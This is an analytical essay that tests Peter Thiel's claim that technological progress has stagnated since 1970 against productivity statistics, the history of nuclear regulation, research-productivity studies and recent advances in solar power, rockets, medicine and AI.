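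Gordon traced American productivity back to the nineteenth century in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). MIT Technology Review's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016) gives his TFP figures since 1920. The last column shows how much more the same workers and machines would produce after fifty years of growth at each rate.

| Period | TFP growth a year | Output after 50 years |
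|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 2.55 times |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 1.33 times |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 1.67 times |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 1.22 times |

Output doubles in 37 years at 1.89 per cent annual growth and in 122 years at 0.57 per cent. If TFP had kept growing at the earlier rate after 1970, the same workers and machines would have produced about 72 per cent more in 2014 than they did.

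Like the slowdown in grain yields, the slowdown in TFP is milder when measured in absolute gains instead of percentages, but it is still large. If TFP is set to 100 in 1920, it was 255 in 1970 and about 337 in 2014, a gain of 3.1 points a year before 1970 and 1.9 points a year afterwards.

The choice of starting date matters more. Gordon found that total factor productivity grew almost three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as it did afterwards or between 1890 and 1920. Around 1900, when electric light and the motor car were arriving, American productivity growth was as modest as in the 1980s. The fifty years that Thiel treats as normal therefore had the fastest growth on record, and what he calls stagnation is a return to roughly the earlier pace.

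Gordon drew much the same contrast as Thiel between bits and atoms. He thinks that since 1970 the big advances have been in entertainment, communication and handling information, while progress slowed in food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, had published *The Great Stagnation* some months before Thiel's essay. He warned that apps and social media were doing little for most people's incomes. He also suspected that official figures overstate recent progress, because statisticians value much of government, health care and schooling at what it costs, so waste counts as output. Salon has objected to magazines crediting Thiel with a thesis that economists such as Carlota Perez were discussing in the 1990s. The objection is fair, and it means the thesis doesn't depend on how well Thiel chose his examples.

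National TFP doesn't show where progress happened, so economists also measure productivity by industry. According to a collection of essays that Lindsey edited for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the industries that produce information technology account for only about 2.5 per cent of output but have supplied most TFP growth since the 1970s. An industry adds to national TFP growth roughly in proportion to its size, so one with 2.5 per cent of output and productivity growing by 16 per cent a year would add 0.4 points. That would leave under 0.2 of Gordon's 0.57 points for the other 97.5 per cent of the economy. In construction, the most plainly physical industry, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson calculated in 2023 that value added per worker was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970.

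### Eric Schmidt's reply

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, argued against Thiel's stagnation thesis at a conference in Aspen in July 2012. As Fortune (2012) reported, he said technology had helped to lift some 2 billion people out of poverty and had brought vital information to nearly everybody. Thiel called him Google's "minister of propaganda" and answered that countries such as China and India could grow by copying what already worked, while only rich countries needed new technology to get richer. Schmidt's point limits the thesis, because China's homes, roads and factories have changed greatly since 1970. Thiel can be right only about technology that no country had before.

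According to *Transcript* (Barnett 2012), Schmidt blamed America's troubles on government spending commitments, bad government and demography. He thought the forty years before 1972 had been golden because the country had a young and growing workforce. Gordon's figures are evidence against this. Hours worked grew by 0.89 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970 and by 1.42 per cent between 1970 and 2006, as the baby boomers grew up and more women took jobs. Growth in output per hour still fell from 2.82 to 1.75 per cent a year. Demography explains much more after 2006, when slower growth in hours accounted for over half of the fall in economic growth.

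Schmidt's argument was stronger on cars, where he pointed to new materials that had improved the ratio of power to weight. Thiel replied that he preferred to look at quantity, and that nobody was going faster. But people also want cars to be safe, and American road deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than two-thirds since 1970, thanks to seat belts, airbags, stronger car bodies and better roads.

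*Thiel v. Schmidt* (2012), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, declared Thiel the winner because of another exchange. Thiel said Google held up to $50 billion in cash, earning almost no interest, because it had run out of ideas for spending it on technology. Schmidt answered that growing companies run short of recruits, buildings and permits before they run short of money. Google has since spent several times that sum on data centres, so it did find ideas, though nearly all of them were in computing.

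### Are the figures missing the digital gains?

GDP, the official measure of output, counts what people pay for. Search engines, maps and video calls are free for most users, so GDP may leave out much of their value. This could make the slowdown look worse than it was, but only if statisticians miss more growth than they used to. If they missed half a point a year both before and after 1970, the slowdown would be as large as the published figures show. Mismeasurement would explain the whole slowdown only if they missed about 1.3 points a year more in 1970–94 than in 1920–70.

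Gordon thinks official statistics missed more of the progress in the earlier period. GDP left out most of the value of running water, indoor toilets and lower infant mortality. The American consumer price index did not include cars until the mid-1930s, after they had become much better and cheaper. Since 1970, statisticians have adjusted prices for improvements in cars and computers.

The best tests concern the second slowdown, which began around 2004. The Mercatus Center's *Silicon Valley Has Not Saved Us from a Productivity Slowdown* puts growth in output per hour at 2.8 per cent a year in the ten years before 2005 and 1.3 per cent afterwards. Over eleven years, that difference adds up to about 17 per cent of output, or some $3 trillion a year by 2015. In 2017, Syverson compared that $3 trillion with published estimates of what internet services are worth to their users, and the largest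 estimate was less than a third of it. He also found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, by amounts unrelated to how much digital technology they used or produced. If the slowdown were explained by a failure to measure the value of apps, the countries with the most digital economies should appear to have slowed the most.

In 2016, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf agreed that official figures understate how fast computers and related equipment improved. But the understatement reduced measured growth more between 1995 and 2004, when American factories made more of this equipment, so correcting it makes the later slowdown in output per hour slightly worse. They treated free online services as a real benefit to people's leisure that doesn't make businesses more productive. This is a reasonable way to measure an economy, though the distinction may not matter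 to someone who talks to a distant grandchild by video every evening.

### Long delays

A new technology can also take decades to improve productivity much. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1919 about half of American factories still had no electricity. Many owners who adopted it began by replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor, and gained little. The big gains came when engineers put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

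Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson call the pattern a productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves ten of them from making goods to redesigning its work around new software. It makes about a tenth less that year, and statisticians don't count the redesign as output, though it is valuable. Later its sales rise without any visible investment. So measured productivity is too low at first and too high afterwards.

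They estimated that counting the hidden investment around computers and software would raise the level of American TFP in 2017 by 15.9 per cent. That is a large amount of missing output, but not enough to explain the slowdown. Even if all of it had built up after 1970, it would add only about 0.3 points a year to growth, and Gordon's average growth rate fell by more than 1.2 points. The big gains from computers came between 1994 and 2004, but even then TFP grew at little more than half the earlier rate. Gordon says most offices had changed over from paper to networked screens by 2005 and have worked in much the same way since.

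Jochen Scholl of the University of Washington made a broader version of the argument in *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a reply to Thiel's New York Times interview. He thinks Thiel wants progress to look like a moon landing. He argues that small advances can add up until they change a whole system, as they did with the internet, and that most breakthroughs combine things that already exist, as the smartphone did with the telephone, the microprocessor and satellite navigation. Scholl also rejects the division between bits and atoms, because computing changes farming, freight and the search for new drugs. He thinks the stagnation is mostly in institutions.

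The road-death figures support his point about small advances. But he gives no figures of his own, and if computing had transformed the physical industries, their productivity should have risen by now. Construction productivity has fallen, even though computers have been on building sites and in architects' offices for forty years.

### Cheaper solar power, rockets and new medicines

Some of Thiel's examples from 2011 have held up better than others. He wrote that "clean tech" had become a euphemism for "energy too expensive to afford", and Gibney wrote in his manifesto that physical limits would prevent wind and solar power from matching conventional energy on price. But the costs of solar power and batteries, both physical technologies, have fallen at a speed more often seen in computing. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants cost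 about 90 per cent less in 2023 than in 2010. The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage to around $110 by 2025.

The manifesto was right that rocket launches would become much cheaper. It put the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit at about $19,000, hardly changed since the 1960s, and predicted that SpaceX, in which Founders Fund had invested, would cut this about tenfold. SpaceX began landing and reusing its boosters a few years later. Its Falcon 9 now carries up to about 17.5 tonnes for an advertised price of around $70 million, or roughly $4,000 a kilogram, a fall of about four-fifths before inflation and more after it.

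In medicine, scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorised an mRNA vaccine that December. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years. In a large trial published in 2021, people taking the obesity drug semaglutide lost about 15 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, against 2.4 per cent for those on a placebo. In a later trial of a newer drug, tirzepatide, people on the highest dose lost about 21 per cent.

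These advances have barely moved the productivity figures, while information technology moved them a lot, because an industry's effect on the national figures depends on its size. Americans spend about 2 per cent of national income on electricity, so if the industry's productivity doubled in ten years, it would add about 0.14 percentage points a year to national TFP. A tenfold fall in launch costs adds much less, since launches are a far smaller industry. American figures also miss much of the gain from making solar panels and batteries, because Chinese factories make most of them, and GDP doesn't count the lives that vaccines save.

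These inventions are therefore good evidence that engineers can still improve physical things, but weak evidence that life in general is improving faster. Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that innovation has slowed, similarly told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that the new technologies then close to use were "amazingly rich" but might not have turned into productivity yet.

### How much of the thesis stands

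American productivity has grown faster since 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts TFP growth at 1.0 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025, up from 0.6 per cent between 2007 and 2019. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in business outside farming has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. Gordon's 2016 forecast of 1.2 per cent a year from 2015 to 2040 looks too low so far, although it was for the whole economy, where productivity usually grows a little more slowly than in business alone.

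One quarter's productivity growth is not enough to tell whether a lasting revival has begun. Quartz (2026) reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 0.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the Bureau's first estimate for the third quarter, 3.6 per cent. A month later the Bureau raised that estimate to 4.9 per cent. Output per hour rose 2.4 per cent over the year to that quarter. Economists have not yet worked out how much of this growth comes from AI.

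Manufacturing has not shared in the recovery. Output per hour in American factories has risen by only 0.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, after 0.1 per cent a year in the twelve years before that. But the Bureau's average since 1987 is 2.0 per cent, so output per hour must have grown by about 3.5 per cent a year between 1987 and 2007. Part of that growth came from improvements in computers and chips, which statisticians count as extra output. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the physical economy stalled around 1970, because manufacturing productivity growth collapsed about 35 years after Thiel's date.

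Thiel is right that American productivity has grown much more slowly since 1970 than in the fifty years before, and neither free digital services nor the delay before new technologies raise productivity comes close to explaining the difference. Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, sensibly adds that progress has slowed from its peak but is still fast by pre-industrial standards. Thiel's account of energy and spaceflight was reasonable in 2011 but is now out of date, and his lifespan figures reflect Americans' health more than the state of medicine. His thesis fits best in the ordinary industries that take up much of people's budgets, such as construction, where output per worker is lower than it was in the 1970s.

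## Why progress slowed: regulation, fear or harder problems

Thiel thinks it is harder to say why progress slowed than how much it slowed. He told The Harvard Salient that such questions are "over-determined", meaning that there were several causes and any one of them might have been enough. He sorts the causes into nature and nurture. The nature explanation is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries and the rest take more effort. Thiel is inclined to blame nurture, by which he means that people began to avoid risk and science became bureaucratic, regulated and, in his word, "feminized". He calls this the more optimistic explanation, presumably because people can change back.

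If each cause were enough on its own to slow progress, removing one would not restart it. But Thiel told The Spectator that new cures and new types of nuclear power require the government to "somewhat deregulate" the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. He therefore seems to mean only that many causes contributed, so it matters how much each one did.

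### Fear and committees

Thiel traces most of these changes to nuclear weapons. After physicists built the atomic bomb and then the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, people began to wonder whether science was a trap. In his account, they acted on this fear only in the 1970s, when they started to regulate and slow research, and environmentalists turned against technology in general. He attributes the 25-year delay to childhood reading. Children born after the war, he says, grew up with Dr. Seuss instead of the more violent Tintin and Hardy Boys stories and were less keen to go to the moon.

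He offers no evidence for this, and the delay is so flexible that almost any change after 1945 could count as a response to the bomb. Americans were already frightened of nuclear war in the 1950s and early 1960s, when their government was promoting reactors and starting the Apollo programme. Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, later built more than fifty reactors.

Caution is easier to trace in particular decisions. In 1973 American regulators banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. The ban ruled out many of the routes Concorde might have flown. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift it.

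Thiel also complains that committees now decide which research to fund. He thinks scientists before the Second World War worked in something like a free market, and that government money at Los Alamos sped up science but also made it more uniform. In the 1950s and 1960s, he says, the military research agency DARPA was one person who knew twenty great people and gave them money. In the 1970s officials found this too arbitrary and brought in formal applications and peer review, in which other scientists in the field judge each proposal. He thinks this leaves less money for eccentrics.

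The dates don't fit well with the claim that peer review slowed progress. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, has used peer review since 1946, through most of the period Thiel admires. DARPA's managers also still choose projects with unusual freedom.

There is better evidence that the way funders choose projects affects the results. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that funds people for several years at a time and tolerates early failure. These biologists wrote highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished biologists with NIH grants, but they also had more flops. In 2015, however, Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that proposals with better review scores led to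 more publications, citations and patents. So reviewers can evidently recognise good proposals, even if they are too cautious about unusual ones.

Thiel is also right that young scientists get few grants, though his figure of 2 per cent of NIH grants for people under 40 looks too low. Ronald Daniels, the president of Johns Hopkins, reported in 2015 that the share of the main type of NIH grant holders aged 36 or younger fell from 18 per cent in 1983 to 3 per cent in 2010. Committees may favour older people. But the economist Benjamin Jones has found that Nobel prizewinners and great inventors did their best work about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. He thinks this is because young scientists have more to learn before they can contribute, which would be a natural cause.

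Thiel's claims about women and diversity policy have much less evidence behind them. When The Spectator asked about the writer Helen Andrews's argument that a "Great Feminisation" had put safety ahead of risk, he said feminisation was part of the shift. He also suggested that replacing eccentric male scientists with "less talented DEI people" (diversity, equity and inclusion) might be a way to make the world harder to blow up, though he added that it is hard to know how intentional such things are. In experiments, women take somewhat fewer risks with money than men on average, but the groups overlap heavily and nobody has shown that the difference slows a country's progress. The timing is also wrong, since women earned only about a tenth of American science and engineering doctorates in 1970. Chang-Tai Hsieh and three colleagues estimated in 2019 that between 20 and 40 per cent of American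 growth in output per person from 1960 to 2010 came from better use of talent, as women and black Americans entered jobs that had been closed to them.

### Thiel's reasons for resisting "nature"

Thiel doesn't rule out natural causes. Ngo and Nixon quote a passage from the 2011 essay in which he gave three possible reasons for the shortage of new drugs: the FDA's intransigence, the fecklessness of biologists and "the incredible complexity of human biology". In June 2026 he told the investor Joe Lonsdale that "maybe we just ran out of ideas", but called this a very pessimistic version, according to the transcript in *Peter Thiel*.

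Thiel resists the idea that the problems got harder mainly because he finds it self-serving. Scientists who failed, he told the Salient, want to say that "the fault was in the stars, not in themselves". Their self-interest is a reason to check what they say, but it doesn't make them wrong. Thiel has a similar interest, since he has invested in nuclear technology and medicines and can blame regulators when those investments disappoint.

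His experience as an investor is a better reason. He says he has seen a decent number of pretty good ideas in both fields and that getting them past regulators is "wickedly tricky". But ideas look better before anyone has tried them. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the development of the US Navy's reactors, complained in 1953 that reactors on paper are always simple, small and cheap, while real ones are late, expensive and complicated. An investor who hears a pitch for a reactor can't know how it would have turned out.

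### Did India's bomb stop nuclear power?

Nuclear power is Thiel's main example of fear stopping a technology. He says the official story blames the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. In his own version, Canada and the United States gave India reactor technology, India tested a bomb in 1974, and governments realised that spreading reactors meant spreading weapons. He says the Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed in the late 1970s, officially to make reactors safe but with the "real mandate" of stopping nuclear proliferation. In the 2011 essay, he had blamed both environmentalism and fear of proliferation.

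Thiel is right that the accidents came too late to explain the halt. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. They later cancelled almost every reactor they had ordered after 1973. But the collapse in orders also has an economic explanation. The oil crisis began in October 1973, and electricity demand, which had been doubling roughly every ten years, grew much more slowly as prices rose. Higher interest rates made slow, expensive projects harder to finance. Utilities also cancelled many coal-fired stations, which fear of nuclear weapons cannot explain.

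Thiel is wrong about when and why Congress created the NRC. President Nixon proposed a separate body to license reactors on 29 June 1973, nearly eleven months before India's nuclear test on 18 May 1974, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that President Ford signed the law in October 1974 and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975.

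Before then, the Atomic Energy Commission had promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics in the 1960s thought its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak, according to the NRC's *Our History*, and by 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to do the two jobs. In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Congress gave this separation as the purpose of the change.

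Thiel's story is partly true, because the senators were worried about bombs. An internal study at the old commission had called the protection of explosive material in private hands "entirely inadequate". The head of its weapons programmes, General Giller, told the Senate committee that some time after 1980 the private sector would hold more plutonium than the government. The committee therefore gave guarding such material the same rank as reactor safety. But it was mainly worried about terrorists stealing plutonium inside the United States, and Giller testified in March 1974, two months before India's test.

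India's test led one congressman to introduce a bill to stop aid to India until it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Congressional Record, 1974). It also led supplier countries to tighten their export rules. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial extraction of plutonium from used fuel, a serious setback for planned reactors that would run on plutonium. Ordinary American power stations didn't need the plutonium, because they run on uranium that isn't enriched enough for a bomb. India had made its plutonium in a research reactor, not a power station. When Thiel told Joe Rogan in 2024 that power plants were only one step from weapons, a reader replied in the comments on *Thiel on AI and Racing with China* that uranium enrichment plants are the bigger danger, because they can also make material for bombs.

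France is a good test of the theory, since it had nuclear weapons and knew what reactors could produce. Its government announced a large reactor-building programme in March 1974 and continued it after India's nuclear test. By the end of the century, France got about three-quarters of its electricity from more than fifty reactors.

### Reactors that companies had permission to build

Thiel told Lonsdale that the NRC "basically hasn't approved a new reactor design in 50 plus years". But the agency certified seven designs between 1997 and 2022, according to its *Backgrounder on New Nuclear Plant Designs*. Only one of the seven, Westinghouse's AP1000, is in use in the United States, at two reactors in Georgia. The certifications of two others expired before anyone in the United States had built either.

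Utilities also got licences for particular sites and didn't use them. NEI's *New Nuclear Plant Status*, a table from the industry's trade association, lists licences issued in 2015 and 2016 for seven reactors in Michigan, Texas, Florida and South Carolina. None has been built. The American Nuclear Society noted that the Michigan utility had not signed a construction contract or announced a commitment to build. By then shale drilling had made gas cheap, and the two American projects already under way were in trouble. The owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The two reactors in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at a cost of more than $30 billion.

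Slow licensing may still have stopped some projects. The Texas developers applied in September 2007, when gas was expensive, and received their licence in February 2016, according to an NRC table. A decision within two years might have led to a finished reactor, or to another abandoned during construction.

Regulators can also make reactors too expensive to build. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the cost of building 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much less in France and Japan, and fell in South Korea. The physics is the same everywhere, so the American increase must come largely from how Americans regulated, designed and managed construction.

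In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues analyzed the costs of building American nuclear plants item by item. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, not from the reactor hardware. The containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Regulation causes some soft costs, since a rule change during construction can force engineers to redesign and workers to start again. The figures therefore can't fully separate the effects of bad rules from those of bad management, but they show that both mattered.

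Recent licensing changes will test Thiel's theory. An executive order of 23 May 2025 directed the NRC to license reactors faster. The NRC made the first major change to its reactor rules under the order on 22 October 2026 (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants may now use test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has demonstrated, though they must still meet every safety requirement and explain how their own design and site differ. Other changes are still only proposals, including a 553-page rewrite of the licensing rules, which Patel calls possibly the most consequential in a generation (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

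Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging nuclear power, which is close to the job Congress took away from the regulator in 1974. Guerra and Khlaaf warned in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute that fast-tracking reactors to power AI could weaken safety and encourage proliferation. If licensing becomes much quicker and reactors still cost as much, regulators were not the main obstacle. If costs do fall, economists will have to work out how much of the fall came from subsidies and data centres' demand for electricity.

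### A hundred times as many PhDs

Thiel uses simple arithmetic to argue that science has declined. He told the Salient that universities produce around 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s. Even if science is progressing as fast as it did in the decade of quantum mechanics and penicillin, he said, the average scientist must be 99 per cent less productive.

The multiple of 100 depends on the starting year. American universities awarded about 600 doctorates in 1920 and 2,300 in 1930, compared with roughly 58,000 a year now. The increase is nearly 100-fold from 1920 but only 25-fold from 1930, and a 25-fold increase would make the fall 96 per cent.

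Thiel presents equal progress as a generous assumption, because he suspects there is less progress now. But nobody has measured the rate of progress, and the 99 per cent figure depends on that assumption. If science now achieves ten times as much as it did in the 1920s, the average scientist is 90 per cent less productive with a 100-fold increase in PhDs, and 60 per cent less productive with a 25-fold increase. Productivity probably did fall, because progress would have to be at least 25 times faster to prevent it.

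The calculation also treats all PhDs as alike. Suppose 1,000 outstanding scientists made all the progress in the 1920s, and 1,000 equally good ones make all of it today alongside 99,000 others whose competent work adds little. Average output per scientist would have fallen by 99 per cent, though the outstanding scientists would be as productive as ever. Many people with PhDs also leave research, and some of the best scientists of the 1920s never had a PhD, including Alexander Fleming, the physician who discovered penicillin.

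### Chips, maize and medicines

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made a much more careful calculation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity, the progress obtained per researcher, as:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. A scientist who earns twice the average therefore counts as two researchers, which partly adjusts for differences among PhDs.

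"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured progress across the American economy by the growth of total factor productivity. Since the 1930s the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold while growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold, or about 98 per cent, which is close to Thiel's figure. At this rate the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

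A national average could mislead, though. If an economy makes more kinds of product every year, its researchers are spread over more of them, and each product might still be improving as fast as ever for the effort put into it. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single products:

| Field | Period | Measure of progress | Change in research productivity a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | Total factor productivity | −5.1% |
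| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Transistors on a chip | −6.8% |
| Maize | 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | −6.2% to −9.9% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | Number approved | −3.5% |

Chip makers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For maize, the result depends on how much farm research is counted as research on yields. Research on new drugs rose ninefold while approvals not quite doubled. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, but then the years of life saved per clinical trial fell steeply.

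As with grain yields, the trend in chip researchers' productivity depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or in absolute gains. Measured by the number of transistors added, they have become far more productive.

The title's question also suggests a natural cause, but the calculation can't establish one. Research productivity would fall in the same way if companies duplicated one another's work or filed patents mainly to block competitors.

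### Are new papers less disruptive?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for the slowdown in 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that when a discovery changes a field, later scientists cite it and stop citing the older work it was built on, but when it only adds to the field, they cite both.

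The score depends on how later papers cite the new paper and its references. Suppose ten later papers cite only the new paper, five cite it together with its references, and five cite only the references. The score is (10 − 5) ÷ 20, or 0.25. It can run from −1, for work that only consolidates a field, to 1, for work that replaces everything before it. Park and colleagues counted citations in the five years after publication. The average score for physical science papers fell from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010, and the average for drug and medical patents fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total rose sharply, much as Thiel assumes in his arithmetic.

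In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues found that missing references made early science look more disruptive than it was. If the database has no references for a paper, no later paper can be recorded as citing them, so the paper automatically gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1. Old records are more likely to have this gap. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remained even when they used their critics' data and exclusions.

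Alexander Petersen and colleagues had separately objected that papers now have much longer lists of references, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of them by chance, which lowers scores. The fall of more than 90 per cent is therefore too large to take at face value. A smaller decline may be real, but it is weaker evidence of a slowdown than the figures for chips and crops, which are based on direct counts.

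### Finding ideas and building things

Thiel's examples mix failures to discover something new with failures to keep building what people already know how to build. A natural limit can explain slow discovery, but it can't explain why the same reactor became more expensive in America than in South Korea.

Chips are the best evidence that discovery has become harder. No agency has to approve a new chip, companies choose most of the research without peer review panels, and customers will pay for any improvement. Research productivity still fell about twice as fast in chips as in medicines, which need the FDA's approval. The comparison is rough because the two fields measure progress differently, but if regulation were the main cause, productivity should have fallen faster in medicines.

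In medicine, both explanations have some merit. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They blamed cautious regulators in part, but also pointed out that a new drug has to improve on the good, cheap ones that already exist, which gets harder with every success.

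Thiel suspects that the FDA holds back drugs with mass markets, because paying for them would bankrupt the country, while approving very expensive drugs for rare diseases. Drugs for rare diseases do make up about half of recent approvals, but Congress has rewarded companies for developing them since 1983. The FDA also approved the obesity drugs semaglutide in 2021 and tirzepatide in 2023, even though about 100 million American adults are obese.

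He would also drop the requirement for double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. Safe drugs would reach patients sooner. But about four in ten drugs that enter the last stage of trials fail, mostly because they don't work well enough, and without the trials people would be taking them. Thiel told the Salient that he had invested in psychedelic drugs because he expected patients to know whether they had taken the real drug, which would "hack" the test. If they do know, hope alone might explain why they feel better. Regulators kept blinded trials for the Covid-19 vaccines, and the vaccines still took less than a year because companies overlapped the stages and governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in.

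Thiel's strongest example is construction. He told Lonsdale that a subway in Manhattan costs about a billion dollars a mile, ten times as much as in Paris, and blamed corrupt contracting and unions. The first stretch of the Second Avenue line, which opened in 2017, cost even more, about $2.5 billion a mile. Engineers in both cities know how to dig tunnels, so harder science can't explain the gap. Researchers at New York University's Transit Costs Project blamed oversized stations, too many workers and heavy reliance on consultants. But Paris also has powerful unions and strict safety rules, so New York could cut its costs a great deal without regulating less than France does.

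## Is AI the exception to stagnation?

If rules, fear and bad contracts hold back building and medicine more than the difficulty of the science does, then smarter machines alone won't restart progress in those fields. Thiel has drawn roughly that conclusion. He treats AI as the one large exception to stagnation, but until recently he expected its effects to be no bigger than the internet's.

### Thiel's estimates from 2023 to 2026

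Thiel compared ChatGPT to the iPhone when it was new, but by June 2025 he rated AI higher. He told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that it was more than a "nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, and roughly on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s. He thought the internet had added perhaps a percentage point a year to economic growth for ten or fifteen years, and he wasn't sure that similar growth from AI would end the stagnation. He also wanted missions to Mars and a cure for dementia, but he would accept AI if it was the only progress available.

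By December he was calling AI the only source of growth available, but he told The Spectator that it wasn't big enough to fix the American budget deficit. His own estimate supports this. The federal government borrows about 6 per cent of national income a year and collects about 17 per cent in taxes. An extra point of growth a year for ten years would make the economy about 10 per cent larger. If tax rates and spending stayed the same, taxes would bring in another 1.7 per cent or so of today's national income, less than a third of the gap. Closing the gap would take an economy about 35 per cent larger, or three extra points of growth a year for ten years, and more if AI shifted income from wages to profits, which the United States taxes more lightly.

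Thiel had already used the deficit to test other people's optimism. He told Douthat that Elon Musk expected a billion humanoid robots in America within ten years. Thiel had replied that growth would then take care of the deficit, but Musk still worried about it. Thiel concluded that Musk either hadn't thought it through or was less sure of the robots than he sounded.

In September 2026 Thiel moved further, telling Döpfner on the MD Meets podcast that he had changed his mind "to some extent" about stagnation. According to the archive profile *Peter Thiel*, he still held that progress in the world of atoms had slowed since the 1970s, but he now saw a debate about whether AI was advancing too quickly. The profile also quotes him as saying "I don't think AI is the panacea for everything", in a passage about democracies that have no broad story of growth to offer. It doesn't identify the interview,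 but he made the same point about growth to Döpfner.

Fast progress in AI doesn't contradict the stagnation thesis, which always exempted computing, so this concession is smaller than it sounds. Thiel gave up the assumption that the exception was too small to change the overall picture, but he didn't say how large he now thinks it is.

He also did not join the people who think AI is moving too fast. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called that month for companies to deliberately slow down so that safety work could catch up. Thiel was arguing against AI rules in the same weeks. One of his reasons, according to *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026), was that they could slow down only the United States. He also fears stagnation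 without AI. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement he attacks, summarises him as believing that no other promising technology can prevent it.

### Why Thiel doubts that intelligence is the bottleneck

Many people in AI companies expect AI to design better AI, until machines far cleverer than any person solve the remaining problems of science. When Douthat asked about this, Thiel answered that the world has had plenty of smart people and things got stuck for other reasons. He said some problems, perhaps including dementia, may have no solution. Or the trouble may be cultural, because new cures need odd people who run crazy experiments, and institutions no longer tolerate them. If AI is only "conventionally smart", he said, it may not have the kind of intelligence that matters.

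The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against the worry about conformity. That worry was reasonable in 2025, because developers train models on what people have already written and then adjust them to give answers people approve of. But in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse*.

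Strange ideas are also unusually easy to test in mathematics, because a program can check a proof line by line without anyone having to approve of it first. Testing a strange idea for a medicine takes a laboratory, money, volunteers and a regulator's permission, so an unconventional idea from an AI can still wait years for a trial.

Thiel says much the same about New York's expensive subways. He told Lonsdale in *Peter Thiel* that building them more cheaply doesn't take "a dozen miracles" in technology. He is less gloomy about factories, and thinks AI could bring some manufacturing back to America, perhaps with looser environmental rules. But he warns that this depends on details such as what each robot costs. He calls AI partly a "quantum leap" and partly the next step in 250 years of automation.

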